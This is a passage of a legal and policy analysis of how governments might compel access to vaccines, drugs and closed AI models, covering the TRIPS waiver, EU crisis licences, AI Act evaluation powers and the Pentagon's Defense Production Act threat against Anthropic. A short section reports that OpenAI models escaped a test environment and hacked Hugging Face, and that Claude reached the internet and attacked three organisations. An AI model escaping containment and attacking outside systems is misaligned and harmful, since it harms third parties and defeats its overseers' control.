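Knowledge Ecology International's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) called the result a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction. That is a fair description. The text omits trade secrets and know-how, which the original sponsors had deliberately included. The drug industry's international federation still called the decision a dangerous signal to "all innovative sectors", according to Devex's *Little progress on COVID drugs agreement at WTO, civil society warns*.

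Countries seem to have made little or no use of the decision. The US International Trade Commission found that, as of September 2023, nobody had used a compulsory licence for COVID-19 vaccine patents, according to IPWatchdog's *ITC Report on TRIPS COVID IP Waiver Extension Plays it Safe* (2023). Governments must notify the WTO when they use the decision, and South Centre's *TRIPS Matrix* (2024) listed no notifications for the November 2024 meeting of the TRIPS Council. At the council's November 2026 meeting, one member said that bureaucratic burdens had limited the decision's use, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

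Timing probably explains much of this. By mid-2022 vaccines were no longer scarce worldwide, so few manufacturers had a reason to enter the market. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* adds that five years is fairly short for setting up vaccine production.

### The failure to include tests and treatments

The decision gave members until 17 December 2022 to decide whether to extend it to tests and treatments. That month the US trade representative asked the International Trade Commission to study the matter, and the deadline passed. The commission interviewed people at more than 120 organisations and published a 497-page report in October 2023 that made no recommendation. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International called the study a delaying tactic.

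In December 2023, 65 WTO members again proposed the extension, but the General Council could not agree on it. The TRIPS Council reported in February 2024 that it had not reached consensus either. Knowledge Ecology International's *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP* reports that some members insisted on deleting the word "exhausted" from the draft report, although the talks were effectively over.

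The decision would have suited treatments better than vaccines, because another company can copy a tablet far more easily than a vaccine. Hungary and Russia had already used the ordinary rules to issue compulsory licences for the antiviral remdesivir, and Israel had done the same for lopinavir/ritonavir, an HIV combination that doctors were trying against COVID-19.

Companies also granted voluntary licences. Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 pill Paxlovid through the Medicines Patent Pool, a body that passes licences on to generic manufacturers. Liu regards this as an effective alternative to a waiver, but argues that owners are more willing to share when they face the threat of compulsory licences. But the trade commission studied four treatments and found that 85% of people in upper-middle-income countries lived where the voluntary licences did not allow the sale of any of the four.

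### Whether patents or know-how limited supply

Moderna's vaccine provides some of the best evidence on this question. In October 2020 the company pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other manufacturer brought a copy to market. Li and Guo attribute this to shortages of raw materials and inadequate factories. They add that drug companies often leave important manufacturing steps out of their patents.

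The pledge was an imperfect test because it covered only Moderna's patents and only during the pandemic. The owner of a new plant could still fear a lawsuit from another company, or from Moderna once the pandemic ended.

The least-developed countries are another test case because they already had most of what the proposed waiver would have allowed. TRIPS excused them from protecting both patents and undisclosed information on medicines. Mitchell and colleagues note that Bangladesh, one of these countries, has a vibrant drug industry, but that recent vaccines are much harder to make than other medicines. No Bangladeshi company sold a copy of an existing mRNA vaccine during the pandemic.

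Vaccine production could expand quickly when the owner of the technology helped. Within months in 2020, Moderna taught the Swiss contract manufacturer Lonza to make its vaccine, and the Serum Institute of India produced AstraZeneca's vaccine on a huge scale after receiving the technology. The trade commission found the same advantage in voluntary licences for treatments, some of which came with manufacturing know-how and help with regulators that countries relying on compulsory licences did not get.

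For mRNA vaccines in 2021, know-how, ingredients and suitable factories were probably bigger obstacles than patents. Opponents of the waiver argued that the rules should therefore stay as they were. But if a company's refusal to share know-how delays production, a state could equally conclude that it needs a stronger power than a waiver. Two projects tried to overcome that refusal, one by working out the process independently and the other by compelling the company to explain it.

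### The mRNA hub in South Africa

In June 2021 the WHO chose a South African group to host a technology transfer hub, a centre that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to do the same. Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, would develop the process, and the vaccine maker Biovac would be the first to receive it. The WHO hoped that Moderna or Pfizer and its partner BioNTech would share their know-how, but none of them did.

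Afrigen decided to copy Moderna's vaccine partly because of the patent pledge and because much about the vaccine was public. Researchers at Stanford University had worked out its genetic sequence from leftover doses and posted it online. South African university scientists who already worked with mRNA helped with the first steps. In early 2022, about eight months after the WHO's announcement, Afrigen had its first laboratory batch.

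Developing a usable vaccine from that batch took much longer. Afrigen still had to make larger quantities to pharmaceutical standards, test them in animals and prepare human trials. Those trials had not begun when the WHO declared the global COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023. By then, the programme had 15 partner manufacturers around the world, and its members were turning to vaccines for other diseases.

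Moderna's chairman, Noubar Afeyan, said in October 2021 that expanding the company's own production was the best way to supply the world. A consultancy working for BioNTech urged South African officials to stop the hub's project, arguing that it was unlikely to succeed and would infringe patents. The hub did come too late to be a source of COVID-19 vaccines, but its supporters valued it mainly as preparation for the next pandemic. It did better on that measure, because it showed that a capable laboratory could reconstruct the vaccine without the maker's help and then train others.

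### The proposal to compel Moderna's know-how

In August 2021 three American health-law advocates, Zain Rizvi, Jishian Ravinthiran and Amy Kapczynski, argued that President Biden could use the DPA to order Moderna to share its know-how with the hub. The act lets the president allocate "materials" for national defence, and it defines materials to include related technical information. In their view, he could therefore allocate Moderna's manufacturing instructions to other producers much as he might allocate steel. The policy case was strong, since taxpayers had paid for much of the vaccine's development and new variants arising abroad threatened Americans too.

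The legal argument was weaker. The act refers to technical information "ancillary to the use of" materials, which may mean a manual shipped with them rather than the secrets of a whole production process. Courts had no clear precedent for this use of the power. A judge might also have doubted that sharing such secrets with a factory in Cape Town counted as American national defence, although the act defines that term to include some kinds of foreign assistance. Moderna could have demanded compensation for losing its secrets.

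There was also the practical objection that Moderna's engineers would have had to answer questions, visit plants and correct mistakes when the company needed them for its own production. The Biden administration never issued such an order, so no court ruled on these issues.

### The security exception

A state that cannot get a waiver from the WTO might rely on Article 73, the security exception in TRIPS. Knowledge Ecology International suggested in 2024 that the TRIPS Council explore it for future pandemics. A government can act on the exception immediately, without a vote, though another member may challenge the action afterwards.

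A WTO panel first applied Article 73 in June 2020, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar in 2017. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing the Qatari company beIN's sports channels, and Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. Saudi measures also made it hard for beIN to hire Saudi lawyers to protect its rights.

The panel asked whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations, whether Saudi Arabia had acted during it, and whether Saudi Arabia had explained its essential security interests well enough. It then asked whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that Saudi Arabia could not plausibly have considered them necessary. The break in relations with Qatar was serious enough to count as an emergency. The obstacles to hiring lawyers passed the last test because they fitted a policy of ending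 contact with Qatar, but the failure to prosecute the pirate beoutQ did not pass because it had no plausible connection with that policy.

Under the ruling, a government can set aside intellectual property duties for security reasons, but it must be able to connect each measure to the emergency. The ruling has limited authority because the WTO never adopted the report. Saudi Arabia appealed when the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022.

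Whether an epidemic alone is an emergency "in international relations" is unsettled. The trade lawyer Frederick Abbott argued in 2020 that COVID-19 qualified. However, the panel had followed an earlier case about Russia and Ukraine, which described such emergencies as situations of armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability around a state. A war clearly fits that description, and a large cyberattack by another government might. An epidemic that closes borders and overwhelms hospitals may also fit, but a state would be taking a risk by relying on that argument.

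### What a waiver would do for a state that wants a closed AI model

If WTO members adopted the October 2020 text for frontier AI models needed to fight an epidemic, the parliament of the health ministry's country could suspend the developer's patents and copyright within its territory. Local engineers could then use patented training methods and copy any of the developer's software they already had, but they would still have to build and train their own model.

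Suspending trade secret duties would matter more. Parliament could then legalise the use of leaked weights, or of weights the state had taken from a data centre on its territory. Weights are easier to copy and use than a vaccine process, so this part of a waiver could be more useful for AI than it was for vaccines, but only once a copy was available.

A waiver would not produce that copy. It would not oblige the developer to send the weights, maintain remote access, lift its usage restrictions or lend its engineers. The home country's criminal law and export controls would also remain in force, so an employee who leaked the weights could still go to prison there. An unreleased model, like the one the ministry wants, may have no copy abroad.

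The ministry also could not easily follow Afrigen's example. Anyone with a leftover dose of Moderna's vaccine could read its genetic sequence, but users of a closed model receive only its answers, not its weights. The ministry could train a second model on those answers, although contract terms forbid this. TRIPS does not govern those terms, so parliament could make them unenforceable without a waiver, but the developer could still close the ministry's account.

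A waiver like the one ministers adopted in June 2022 would give the ministry almost nothing. It would cover patents, which do not protect the weights, and only developing countries could use it. Its main benefit would be permission to export products made under the licence, but the ministry would have no model to run or export.

An AI waiver would probably face more political resistance than the waiver proposed in 2020. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States would have to agree to the waiver or at least not block it. During a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, it agreed to loosen the rules only on vaccine patents. Even if it agreed to more next time, a negotiation as long as the last one would take twenty months, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then.

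A new waiver would also need to rule out "non-violation" complaints, in which a WTO member argues that a measure has deprived it of expected benefits without breaking any rule. The 2022 decision ruled out such complaints against measures that complied with it. That protection matters more now because a long-standing moratorium on these complaints under TRIPS has lapsed (Munoz Tellez and Syam, *Pending the Moratorium*, 2026).

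In a war or a serious cyberattack, Article 73 would give a government much the same legal freedom as a waiver, without the wait for other members to agree. The government could plausibly connect its use of a leaked or seized model to its defence. But the exception only excuses a state from its own treaty duties, so a government cannot use it to make a foreign company deliver anything. Of the measures proposed during the pandemic, only the DPA order was meant to make a company hand over its know-how, and only the United States could have issued it.

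## The European Union's crisis licence and its powers over AI models

During the COVID-19 dispute, the EU argued that governments should rely on compulsory licences rather than a waiver, but it had no EU-wide compulsory licence at the time. Each member state could license patents only within its own borders, which is awkward when one country makes a vaccine's ingredients and another fills the vials. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) now lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, grant a single licence for all 27 member states.

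The Commission also has powers over AI models under the AI Act, and over scarce goods under a law on disruptions to the EU's internal market. Neither of these laws, nor the one on crisis licences, contains a power to use a closed model in an emergency, although they are the obvious places to look for one.

### How the crisis licence works

The Commission can grant a Union licence only during one of three kinds of declared emergency. The first is a public health emergency, which the Commission can declare for the whole EU. Once that is declared, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can activate the second, a set of extra measures to secure medical supplies. The third is an internal market emergency, which the Council can declare when a crisis severely disrupts the movement of goods, services or people. Wars and cyberattacks are not listed, but either might count as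 an internal market emergency if it disrupted enough trade. Even then, the licence could not cover defence-related products.

Using the patented invention must also be necessary to supply a "crisis-relevant product", meaning one indispensable for responding to the crisis. The Commission can grant the licence only as a last resort, after concluding that other means, such as a voluntary licence, would take too long and would not secure the product. A patent owner can therefore usually stop the process by making a decent offer, much as Bayer did with Cipro.

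The Commission first publishes a notice naming the scarce product and, if known, the patents and their owners. An advisory body of national representatives collects comments and gives an opinion, which the Commission may reject if it explains why. The Commission then sends the draft terms to the owner and possible licensees for more comments. Finally, a committee of member states must support the licence, and the Commission cannot go ahead if the committee delivers no opinion. In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt the licence first and consult the committee afterwards. The regulation sets no overall deadline.

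The licence is narrow. It is non-exclusive, applies only in the EU, caps the quantity of products and expires when the emergency ends. The licensee may not export the products. It must label them and publish how many it makes and where they go.

The Commission also decides what the licensee pays. It applies the TRIPS standard of adequate payment and considers any public money that helped develop the invention. Under the preamble, it should also consider how much of the research costs the owner has already recovered.

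Only the licensee faces penalties. The Commission can fine it up to €300,000 for breaking the licence's terms, or up to €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized company. The Commission can also charge a larger company up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day until it complies. Under the regulation, patent owners must not undermine the licensing process, but they face no fine if they do.

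The regulation took effect on 19 January 2026.

### How the negotiators treated trade secrets

The Commission proposed the licence in 2023, and the European Parliament adopted its first position in March 2024. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in May 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 December, according to its *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025).

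One issue was whether a patent owner should also have to reveal its trade secrets. The compromise that national ambassadors approved in June 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), ruled this out. Under its preamble, nothing in the regulation obliges anyone to disclose know-how or technological information protected as trade secrets, though companies remain free to share them by agreement. The final preamble keeps this wording almost unchanged, and Article 2 reads: "This Regulation does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets." The same article leaves EU law on copyright, databases and trade secrets unchanged.

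In a statement carried by Press Club, the Council presented the lack of any duty to disclose as one of the deal's main features. Krzysztof Paszyk, the Polish minister who spoke for the Council, said Europe was better prepared for the next crisis while protecting intellectual property well. The European Commission called the licence an important addition to the EU's crisis tools in *Commission welcomes political agreement on compulsory licensing to enhance EU crisis resilience*.

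This compromise would have done little about the shortage that prompted it. A Union licence would have given a vaccine factory more legal certainty than Moderna's patent pledge, because it could have covered other companies' patents too. But it would have given the factory no more help with making the vaccine. The EU could probably have compelled companies to share trade secrets, since Levine and Sarnoff argue that TRIPS allows governments to do this.

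The deal also left chips and gas outside the licence. The Commission must review the list of emergencies by the end of 2027, paying particular attention to semiconductors for medical equipment.

### Trying to license a closed model

Suppose that the health ministry's epidemic has spread across Europe, and that the developer holding back the model is American. The Commission wants a European computing centre to run the model for researchers. It would have to answer these questions:

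1. Has the EU declared an emergency (Article 4)? Yes, because the Commission has recognised a public health emergency.
2. Is the model a crisis-relevant product (Article 3)? Perhaps. The definition is not limited to physical objects, but much of the regulation assumes them, with its rules on packaging, customs codes and maximum quantities. The Commission could try treating the new drugs as the product and the model as a process for making them. That is a weaker argument, because the regulation covers processes needed to manufacture a product, and the model only helps to discover one.
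3. Does a European patent stand in the way (Articles 2, 4 and 8)? The Commission must name a patent, a published application or a similar right in force in at least one member state. The developer may have some that cover ways of training or running models. If it has none, there is nothing to license. An American patent with no European counterpart does not count, since people in Europe are already free to use the invention.
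4. Is the licence a last resort (Article 4)? Probably, because the developer has refused. If it offered remote access on acceptable terms, the Commission would have to stop, but it would also have most of what it wanted.
5. Have the developer and the advisory body had their say (Articles 6 and 7)? This takes time but should not prevent a licence.
6. Can the computing centre use the invention quickly to supply the product (Article 5)? It has chips and engineers but not the weights, so it cannot supply this model.

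The licence stops being useful at the sixth question, because the computing centre needs the model's weights and the regulation gives the Commission no way to obtain them. Weights are probably trade secrets, which the developer does not have to disclose. Even if a court decided they were not, no article of the regulation obliges a patent owner to deliver anything.

If the Commission granted the licence anyway, the centre would receive a document listing the patents, the duration, the payment and the maximum quantity. The centre could then use the patented methods to build or run a different model, and would have to pay the developer. The Commission might argue that the developer was undermining the licensing process by keeping the weights, but this is hard to reconcile with the rule on trade secrets, and the Commission could not fine the developer even if the argument was right.

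A Union licence would be more useful when a company already has everything it needs except legal permission. If a model that researchers could already use suggested that an existing patented drug would work against the virus, the Commission could license other manufacturers to make the drug. A licence might also help a European company that had downloaded an open-weight model but could not run it without infringing a patent.

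### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes frontier models. According to European Commission guidance, these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. National authorities enforce most of the act, but JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that only the Commission enforces the rules on these models, through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

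*Article 91* of the act lets the Commission start by requesting documents and other information. If these are not enough to tell whether a company is obeying the act, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, for example after a warning from the act's scientific panel. *Article 92* provides for access to the model through an API (the kind of connection customers' software uses) or by other technical means, including access to source code.

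The detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. They entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and everything else that the company's own employees can reach. It can also set a minimum speed for the model's answers and require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are doing.

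These powers are broad, but the Commission can use them only to evaluate the model. Each request must state its purpose, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The table compares these powers with the ladder of demands a state might make of a developer.

| Demand | What the AI Act allows |
|---|---|
| Information for inspection | Yes, to check compliance or investigate systemic risk |
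| Priority in the queue | Only the speed that an evaluation needs |
| Use without usage restrictions | Only for evaluators |
| Retraining | Possibly, to reduce a risk |
| A copy of the weights | Access for evaluators, but no stated right to keep a copy |
| Know-how and staff | Documents and answers, but no loan of engineers |
| Ownership | No |

Testing a model overlaps somewhat with using it. An evaluator checking whether a model could help someone design a pathogen might find a promising idea for a drug. But the Commission could not give thousands of virologists access for months and call it an evaluation. A developer would have a strong case against such a decision in the EU's courts.

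The Commission's other powers mostly keep models off the market. Under *Article 93* of the act, it can ask a company to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can issue a form of denial order, blocking a model even before opening formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the act.

A company that breaks the rules or refuses a valid request can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a large developer, this is a far more serious threat than the fines under the crisis licence.

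The Commission cannot use any of these powers to make a developer serve a hospital, lift a usage restriction for virologists or relax a safeguard. It also could not have used them to give the EU's cybersecurity agency working use of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model the agency tried to obtain in 2026. The threat of a fine might still make a developer more cooperative in negotiations. But EU courts can annul measures adopted for an improper purpose, so the Commission could not safely punish a company under the AI Act merely for refusing to help in an epidemic. Banning the company's models would also be counterproductive, because Europeans would then have even less access.

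### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's new powers face their first test over two incidents from the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, seeking more detail about the breaches and asking whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

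On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This was still the case on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

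It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the act's reach. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the act does not cover internal testing, the Commission may be unable even to inspect a model that the developer has not put on the market. If it does, the Commission could examine the model and demand better precautions, but it still could not use the model.

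### Priority-rated requests

The European Union's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, lets the Commission ask a company to put emergency supplies ahead of its other orders.

The Council must first declare an internal market emergency, for up to six months at a time, and list the goods and services that matter for the crisis. If there is a severe and persistent shortage of a listed good and the act's other measures would not solve it, the Commission can send a "priority-rated request" to a company established in the EU. The price must be fair and take account of the business the company would give up.

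A company that accepts must put the request ahead of its existing contracts. The act protects it from liability under member states' contract law for the orders it has to delay. If the company fails to deliver, either deliberately or through gross negligence, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000.

The Commission could not use this procedure to get access to a model on the developer's servers, because priority-rated requests cover only goods and remote access is a service. A lawyer might argue that a file of weights is a good, but an American developer's European subsidiary may have no weights to deliver. Any company, including a European developer, could also refuse the request, and the act requires the Commission to say so in the request. The procedure also could not speed up deliveries of AI chips to a European computing centre, because the act excludes semiconductors.

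The act offers some help with services. If AI services became indispensable to the response, the Council could put them on its list. The Commission could then require companies, normally within 20 working days, to report disruptions and shortages or explain why they could not. It could recommend that member states expand the capacity of these services or share what they had. It could also buy access on behalf of two or more member states.

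Joint buying is probably the most practical of these options. A developer would be more reluctant to turn away a large group of governments than a single health ministry, but it could still refuse to sell.

The act leaves national security to the member states, so a government could still use its own defence or requisition laws against companies and equipment within its reach.

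## The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic

The US Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the government broader powers of compulsion than these EU laws, and most frontier developers are American companies. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic lift two restrictions on its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth blacklisted the company instead of issuing a DPA order, so no court has decided whether such an order would have been lawful. The act's wording makes some demands much easier to defend than others.

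### What the two sides wanted

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's later uses. The contract the Pentagon signed in the summer of 2025 ruled out using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

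In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude but would not give up its two restrictions. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate fundamental rights. It also said the restrictions had not affected any government mission.

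Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the same case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

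This is a reasonable concern for a military planner. But the Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it signed the contract, and it could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would use the DPA to compel it to provide its technology on those terms.

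Anthropic did not comply. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from contracts. He also barred anyone doing business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers. According to The Wall Street Journal, US forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement.

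Within a week, the government went from treating Claude as indispensable to treating it as too risky to buy. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought this contradiction would badly damage the government's case in court. The designation was also a strange outcome because it committed the Pentagon to removing Claude altogether, when the department had wanted to use it more.

The blacklisting, though, arguably put more pressure on Anthropic than a DPA order would have. Amazon and Google, which supply the computing Anthropic needs to run its models, are also military contractors. If they had obeyed Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, the company could have lost much of its business with private customers too.

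### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Hegseth relied on two laws about supply chain risk. Before 2026, the only publicly reported use of either was an order in September 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the laws provide different routes for a challenge.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
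| Notice to the company | None | Normally 30 days, but the Pentagon acted at once on grounds of urgency |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Latest ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also found that the administration had denied the company a fair process and that the designation broke the law it was based on. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, since nobody disputed that it could choose its own supplier.

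In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It contrasted the financial harm to "a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk".

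That phrase is the main legal weakness in the government's position. Section 3252 describes an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, which sounds more like a foreign spy than an American company enforcing its contract. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements showed that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

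On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the wider bans remain blocked.

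### The powers in the DPA

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War and designed its powers of compulsion for factories. The act lets the president demand information from a company, require it to fill one order before others, make it accept a contract, or direct how it distributes what it produces.

Title VII of the act lets the government gather information. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their training of the most powerful models, the results of safety tests, and who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's use of the act makes it harder for a developer to argue that it does not apply to AI at all, but reporting on a model is a much lighter obligation than supplying it.

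Hegseth was probably threatening to use powers under Title I. The first of these lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work. The government routinely places such contracts, called "rated orders", including for software and IT services.

The president can also require a company to accept a contract if he finds that the company can perform it. His allocation power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers, but has barely used it since. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, wrote that language this broad is the sort government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

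A company that receives a rated order normally has to accept it, but the Commerce Department's regulations allow it to refuse on several grounds. It may refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

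The Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order even if the company has grounds to refuse it. Those grounds therefore protect a developer less against a determined president than against an ordinary procurement officer. If the department overrode them, the developer would have to argue that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the order.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and continued refusal would then be contempt. Rozenshtein expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to block the order, which a judge can do within a few days.

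### Priority use of the existing model

The Pentagon would have a strong case if it wanted only to have Claude answer its requests before those of other customers, because it would be buying a service that Anthropic already sells, on the usual terms. Nobody in the February dispute questioned its power to demand this priority.

Anthropic's best reply would have been that the Pentagon did not need a priority order. Such an order helps when something is scarce, and a shortage of computing can slow down a popular model. But the Pentagon already had Claude and was complaining about what it could not do with it. Priority access would have left both restrictions on Claude's use in place.

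The power is more useful in an emergency that causes demand to surge. During a large cyberattack, for example, thousands of companies might use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. A priority order could reserve computing for hospitals and power stations, provided they had contracts that the government could rate.

An unreleased model is a harder case. Suppose the ministry seeking epidemic drugs were the US health department and the developer were American. The government could argue that it was not asking for a new product, because the model already exists. The developer could answer that it had never supplied the model to anyone and used it only for its own research, which is a ground for refusing. The government would then have to override that ground or rely on allocation, and either would go beyond routine use of the act.

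### Use without the restrictions

Hegseth was most likely demanding the same model without the two contractual restrictions. Whether the DPA allows this depends largely on whether Claude without those restrictions counts as an existing product or a new one.

The government's best argument is that only the terms of sale would change, while the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same. A company may normally insist on its established terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could also use allocation, since the act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. A requirement to allow all lawful uses is arguably such a condition.

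Anthropic could reply that the usage restrictions are part of the service it sells. If it offers nobody a version of Claude for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon is ordering something the company does not supply. This argument would be weaker if Anthropic had relaxed the same restrictions for another customer, because the unrestricted service would then already exist.

Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for himself and two other justices, saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws. He took the fact that no president had used the claimed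 power before as a sign that it did not exist. No president has used the DPA to rewrite a software company's acceptable use rules either.

The government has a better answer here than it had on tariffs, because Congress plainly meant the DPA to let the president direct private companies. The dispute is about how far that power goes. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein judged that the breadth of the allocation power favoured the government. His concession carries some weight because he had little sympathy for Hegseth's position and later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

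However, a victory might have given the Pentagon less than it expected. The order would have stopped Anthropic from enforcing its contract terms, but Claude could still have refused some tasks because of its training.

### Forced retraining

To change those refusals, the government would have to order Anthropic to train a different version of Claude. That version looks much more like a new product, and Baker found that the DPA does not clearly oblige companies to make products they do not ordinarily supply. He wrote that if Congress had wanted the government to have such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law."

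The government has some support for a broader reading. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security both say that companies can be made to accept such orders. The act's definition of "services" also includes the development of a "critical technology item", and the government could describe retraining that way. But even if that definition covers retraining, Congress did not necessarily mean to force unwilling engineers to do it. The major questions doctrine would also count more heavily against the government here than in a dispute about terms of sale.

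The closest precedents are the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. In the best-known case, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable some of an iPhone's security features. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the courts settled it. In a New York drug case, another magistrate judge refused a request for help with a locked iPhone. He concluded that the government was asking him to grant it a power that Congress had chosen not to give.

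A developer could use the New York ruling to argue that the government may not force a company's engineers to defeat the protections in their own product. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders to support their existing powers. The DPA explicitly gives the government power over industry, so the government would be in a stronger position than the FBI was. The two conflicting decisions also came from magistrate judges and would not bind another court.

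Forced retraining could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. Anthropic could argue that training Claude involves editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far this principle extends.

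The government might reply that a model used inside the Pentagon publishes nothing in Anthropic's name. An officer who asks Claude to analyse satellite images is using a tool, and few people would take its answer for the company's opinion. This reply seems fairly strong for a targeting system, but weaker if the government ordered changes to what a public chatbot tells users about politics. Judge Lin's ruling does not settle the point, because it concerned punishment for Anthropic's statements about AI safety, not whether training a model is speech.

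If the government instead demanded the weights so that its own engineers could retrain the model, it would need a broad reading of the word "materials" in the DPA. The proposal to share Moderna's know-how relied on a similar reading.

### Why the threat did not work

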